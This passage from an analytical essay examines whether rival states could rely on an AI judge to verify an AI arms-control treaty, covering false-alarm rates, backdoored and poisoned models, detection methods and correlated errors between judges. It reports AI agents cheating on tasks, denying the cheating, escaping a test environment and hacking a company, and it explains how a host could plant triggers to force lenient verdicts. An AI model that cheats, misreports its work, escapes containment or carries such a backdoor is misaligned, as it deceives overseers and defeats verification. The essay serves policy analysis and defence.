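An AI judge in a sealed room has no boss, so this pressure may be weaker there. A host could still plant a memo in which a senior official says that the inspectors have already found a project lawful. The parties could test for this by giving the judge the same files with and without the memo and counting how often the verdict changes.

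A procedural change may help. Ma and colleagues later required a separate AI checker to approve the evidence before the reviewer could file a report. The checker didn't see who had made the claim. In 20 new runs with one model, no report blamed the supplier.

### Nine real alarms among 109

Even an AI judge that is nearly always right can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose it carries out 10,000 audits, 10 of which involve a real violation. It catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant cases. Its verdict is then correct in 99 per cent of the audits, but it raises about 100 false alarms and only 9 true ones.

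The false-alarm rate makes a great difference here:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The proposed systems would make a very large number of checks. Scher suggests that an AI screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. Cankaya expects millions of computing jobs to go through screening every day, even if the inspector samples only a small share of them. With a million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would mean about 100 false alarms a day.

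Current tests are too small to establish false-alarm rates this low. A judge would have to assess 3,000 compliant cases without a false alarm to give 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used six problem-free files. A judge that wrongly flagged 39 per cent of such files would still have about a one in twenty chance of accepting all six. The other 56 records in EAIR can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate because they contained problems.

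Collecting thousands of realistic cases would take a lot of work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych confirmed 92 mismatches after starting with 10,636 problem reports and 171 reproduction studies. For a treaty, specialists would also have to verify that each case labelled compliant really was. The best cases would come from the laboratories least willing to share them.

### Cheating under cover of false alarms

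A host could try to hide its violations among false alarms. Two people raised this objection in online replies to Cankaya's paper, and one added that the rate of false alarms depends on the detector. That rate limits how confidently the two states can blame anyone, however they organise their investigations.

In the example above, real violations could easily go unnoticed among the false alarms. An honest host that goes through 10,000 audits would get about 100 false alarms, usually between about 80 and 120 by chance. Nine real violations would raise the total to about 109, which is within that range.

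The objection is strong if the inspectors only count alarms, but much weaker if they investigate some of them. If they thoroughly examine 20 of the 109 alarms, chosen at random, they have an 85 per cent chance of including at least one real violation. The chance would be 2 per cent if they examined 20 of the original 10,000 cases instead. So even a judge whose alarms are mostly false can help investigators decide where to look. It helps less if the host has only one violation to hide, because 20 investigations would then include it only about 18 per cent of the time.

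About 18 of the 20 alarms would be false, and investigating each one could expose some of the host's lawful secrets. The inspector might have to repeat the process every year. A host could reasonably insist on a false-alarm rate much lower than 1 per cent before accepting a judge.

Cankaya's proposed investigation, in which the host discloses more at each step, should work well for technical faults. For example, if a fingerprint failed to match because a cosmic ray had changed one bit in memory, the investigators could repeat the calculation, and the random fault would be unlikely to happen again.

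An AI judge's mistakes are harder to investigate, because a rerun may repeat them and there is no faulty part to find. An investigation could instead start by asking the judge, inside the sealed room, a narrower question about the passage it cited. The host could then add any evidence that explains the passage. If that didn't settle the matter, someone both sides accept might have to read the file.

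The pattern of alarms could help investigators decide where to start. If 100 false alarms were spread evenly over 20 sites, each site would have about five. Nine real violations at one site would bring its total to 14, and chance alone would produce a total that high at even one of the 20 sites in fewer than 2 per cent of years. A careful host would spread its violations over several sites to avoid creating such a cluster. An honest laboratory could also produce a cluster if it did a lot of lawful research close to the treaty's limits.

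## Whether two rival states could trust the same AI judge

An investigation can correct an AI judge's honest mistakes, but each state may also suspect the other of rigging the judge. The host state fears that a rigged judge could pass secrets through its verdicts or accuse an innocent laboratory, while the inspecting state fears that it could clear a guilty host.

Warhead inspectors had a similar problem, because whichever side last examined a machine in private could have altered it. An AI model is easier to protect from this because anyone can copy it exactly. Each state can study its own copy for years, then check on the day of the inspection that the weights in the sealed environment have the same fingerprint. The states then don't need to trust whoever handled the judge last, but they still have to trust whoever trained it.

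Certifying an AI judge, which means assuring the host that it won't leak more than agreed, is much easier than authenticating it, which means assuring the inspector that its verdicts can be trusted. The filter on the judge's answers would keep leaks within the agreed limit even if the judge came from the rival's intelligence service. The inspector has no such protection, because a single false "compliant" verdict is enough to clear a guilty host.

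### Why reading the weights does not settle it

Both states could examine every weight and still not know whether the judge contains a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any practical search. Their theorems are about classifiers that give one of two answers, as a judge does when its only possible verdicts are "compliant" and "not compliant".

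Suppose honest training produces a classifier h, while dishonest training produces a similar classifier h′ and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input x into an input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. This backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the model) can tell h′ from h without the key.

The first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who can query the model but not see its weights can't find even one input on which the original model and the backdoored one differ. A tester with the weights might still notice what was added to create the backdoor.

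The second theorem applies to testers who have the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain problems are too hard to solve, such as finding short paths in high-dimensional grids or patterns hidden in random data. It covers only two simple kinds of model, not language models. The theorem is therefore a serious warning about AI judges, but it doesn't prove that nobody could ever show that one is free of tampering.

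Testing may not find the trigger. If it is a string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take nearly 390,000 years.

An honest trainer could also produce a backdoored judge if somebody else had tampered with the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

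For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Gibberish would be easy to filter out, but documents that taught a judge to be lenient might look ordinary. The experiments did not test that kind of behaviour or use models as large as a treaty's judge would probably be.

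### Searching for backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, highlights two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when analysts have other models for comparison, but the oddities are fainter in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It did better in the programme's contests but takes much more computing.

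Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods of detecting backdoors obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The teams also couldn't be sure that removing a known backdoor left nothing behind.

TrojAI's researchers also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models acquire by accident. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. A state that found a trigger in its rival's model might therefore be unable to show that anyone had put it there.

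Some newer results are better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

The scanner depends on models repeating parts of their training text, including the trigger, when they write freely. This works less well when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to that topic.

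*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It caught every backdoor in its tests, all of which used small models. The first version also flagged two of six clean models because each training step had changed their weights by less than usual. A correction removed both false alarms. But the method needs clean models for comparison, so two rival states would first have to agree on which models were clean.

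Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about backdoors planted only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender who has the weights, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can learn to recognise the trigger, because the attacker's own training procedure is a way of learning it. This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors enter through the random numbers or the weights. The result offers little help before an inspection, when the inspector has no examples of the trigger.

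Catching a backdoor in action may be easier than finding it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In experiments on deliberately backdoored models, a detector given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one normal case could tell which was which more than 99 per cent of the time. Some detectors needed no information about the trigger. Such a detector could monitor the judge in the sealed environment and would be simple enough for both states to check. However, a state that knew about the detector could try to train a backdoor that avoids it.

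### A model anyone can download

A public open-weight model gives neither state special access, and independent researchers can study it. But anyone planning to cheat can also rehearse attacks on a private copy. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the judge for known backdoors, but rival states would argue about that check.

Publishing the weights wouldn't reveal the key to a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer. To reduce that risk, the states could choose a model released before anyone proposed the treaty. Glaser and colleagues chose a 1970s processor for their warhead detector for the same reason. An old processor can still compare numbers well, but an old language model would audit poorly, and hosts would have had years to find its weaknesses.

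Choosing the AI judge at random would make it harder for a host to rehearse deceiving it. The states could approve five public models and draw one after the host has handed over the fingerprints of its files. A host that can fool only one of the models would then have a 20 per cent chance of facing that one. The protection is weaker if the same trick works on several models.

### A model that both states train

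The two states could agree on the data, code and settings, then keep a record that lets either side repeat parts of the training exactly. To prevent tampering with the random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest letting the checking side supply them, or having several parties generate them together, which works if at least one party is honest. Either method would block the backdoor in their second theorem.

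Letting each state reject any document it distrusted would not keep out poisoned documents, because neither state could read them all. The states might use only text archived before the negotiations began, which would at least prevent either side from writing new documents to poison the collection.

Joint training would also require the state with better training methods to teach them to its rival or settle for a weaker judge. Training a good judge might also violate the treaty it was meant to enforce. DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds MIRI's proposed training limit, so even a judge only that capable would need an exemption. Both states would then own a copy of a powerful general-purpose model.

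A cheaper option is for the two states to train a public model further together. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoors in some of their experiments, but weakening a backdoor gives little reassurance.

### A third country's model

Rival states have rarely let outsiders inspect for them. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. International institutions were more involved in challenge inspections, which follow up a suspicion, and were responsible for 9 of 13. A neutral judge might therefore be most acceptable when one state has accused the other.

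The two rivals would struggle to find a neutral country with a good enough model. The strongest models are closed and American, and the best open ones are Chinese and some months behind. A third country would probably have to build on one of these and would inherit any backdoor in it. Both rivals would also have reason to spy on its developers or pressure its government.

A neutral country could help without supplying the judge. It could write secret test cases for the judge or run the sealed environment, a role Shumailov and colleagues suggest for a trusted host.

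### Capable models that cheat

Using the best American model would require letting Chinese experts study its weights, which are among the secrets an inspection is supposed to protect. An open Chinese model avoids this problem and may already be capable enough for some of the work. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic considers Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 to be in the same class as its own Mythos model at hacking, which involves finding flaws in unfamiliar code.

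A capable model may still take shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) were among those that cheated most.

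On this evidence, the models that both states could study are also among those most likely to cheat. But a model's developer is a poor predictor of whether it will cheat, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8 per cent of runs. The states would have to test the exact version they meant to use.

In an inspection, a judge might cheat by reporting that it had read files it never opened. The sealed environment can keep its own record of file requests, which would expose this more reliably than asking the judge. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of them did not admit it when asked. These tests don't measure loyalty to a country, and a model that never cheats on ordinary tasks could still contain a backdoor.

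Investigators have already had to choose between a capable tool and an independent one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated using an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's own models. The researchers warned that relying on these models could weaken the investigation. The models may have been the best choice available, but a state would be unlikely to accept an inspection of its rival by the rival's own model.

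### One judge for each side

Each state could instead bring a judge it trusts, and both judges could read the same records on separate computers in the sealed room. The states would then need a rule for combining the two verdicts.

Suppose each judge misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant cases. If p is the chance that one judge makes a certain error, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors, the chance that both make it is

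p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 among judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The table compares that level of correlation with unrelated errors.

| Rule | Correlation | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | – | 10% | 1% |
| Either judge can object | 0 | 1% | 2% |
| Both must object | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
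| Either judge can object | 0.56 | 6% | 1.4% |
| Both must object | 0.56 | 14% | 0.56% |

Shared errors remove much of the benefit of a second judge. In 10,000 audits with 10 real violations, two judges with unrelated errors would agree on about eight true alarms and one false one. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would agree on about nine true alarms and 56 false ones, so an alarm raised by both would usually be false.

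The correlation comes from a test in which three models chose the better of two chatbot answers. They were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models averaged 71 per cent accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time.

An American and a Chinese judge might have less in common than these three models, which are all American, but other evidence suggests they would still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors,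 even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time. When five of them were added to a panel of six leading models, the majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for the three American models alone.

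A state could exploit either rule by rigging its own judge. If one objection is enough, the inspector could make its judge object in every audit, and if both judges must object, the host would have the same veto as in MIRI's design. It would be better to treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate further. With a correlation of 0.56, the two honest judges in the example would disagree in about 87 of every 10,000 audits of compliant work.

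The states could also mix in secret test cases with known answers. A judge that repeatedly erred in its own country's favour would lose its vote. This would catch a crude bias, but not one that appears only when the judge sees a trigger.

### Accepting an unwelcome verdict

The states can give an AI judge 10,000 practice cases, or erase its memory and repeat the inspection, neither of which is possible with a human inspector. They can also prevent the AI judge from reporting anything beyond the verdict.

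The two states could also test whether the host's files contain a backdoor trigger or planted text that forces the judge to return a verdict of "compliant". Software in the sealed environment could copy the files, add a violation from a secret list, and check whether the judge found it. If something in the files forced the verdict, the judge would miss the added violation too. The software would release only a pass or fail. The test would not catch a backdoor that made the judge ignore just one kind of violation, unless that kind was on the list.

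A state that planted a backdoor in a shared judge would leave evidence of it with its rival. The rival could keep its copy of the weights and search them again whenever detection methods improved.

The two states, however, have no shared standard for clearing a model. They would have to agree on how many tests are enough, which scanners to rely on and what to do about natural Trojans. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use, but no such body has authority over both the United States and China.

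Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence on who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades counts for the whole audit, so a high grade for evidence can't make up for an auditor that the host controls. These grades are only part of a standard for trusting an AI judge, because a highly independent judge could still judge compliance badly.

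Clearing a judge might also take too long. The Trilateral Initiative's experts thought that clearing much simpler equipment might take 18 months. If clearing a judge took that long, the judge would be well behind the newest models by its first inspection, and the host could use those newer models to look for ways to fool it.

Even after both states had approved a judge, the host could dismiss a verdict of "not compliant" by claiming that the judge contained a backdoor, and the inspecting state could dismiss "compliant" the same way. It might be impossible to prove either state wrong. Governments have rejected both favourable and unfavourable findings by human inspectors. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded two weeks later. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW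 investigation that had just blamed its ally Syria for a sarin attack.

Those inspectors could publish their reasons, which a sealed judge cannot do. A "not compliant" verdict can become harder to dismiss if staged disclosure leads to a file that people can read for themselves. A "compliant" verdict produces no such file, so a government that already believes its rival is cheating has little reason to change its mind.
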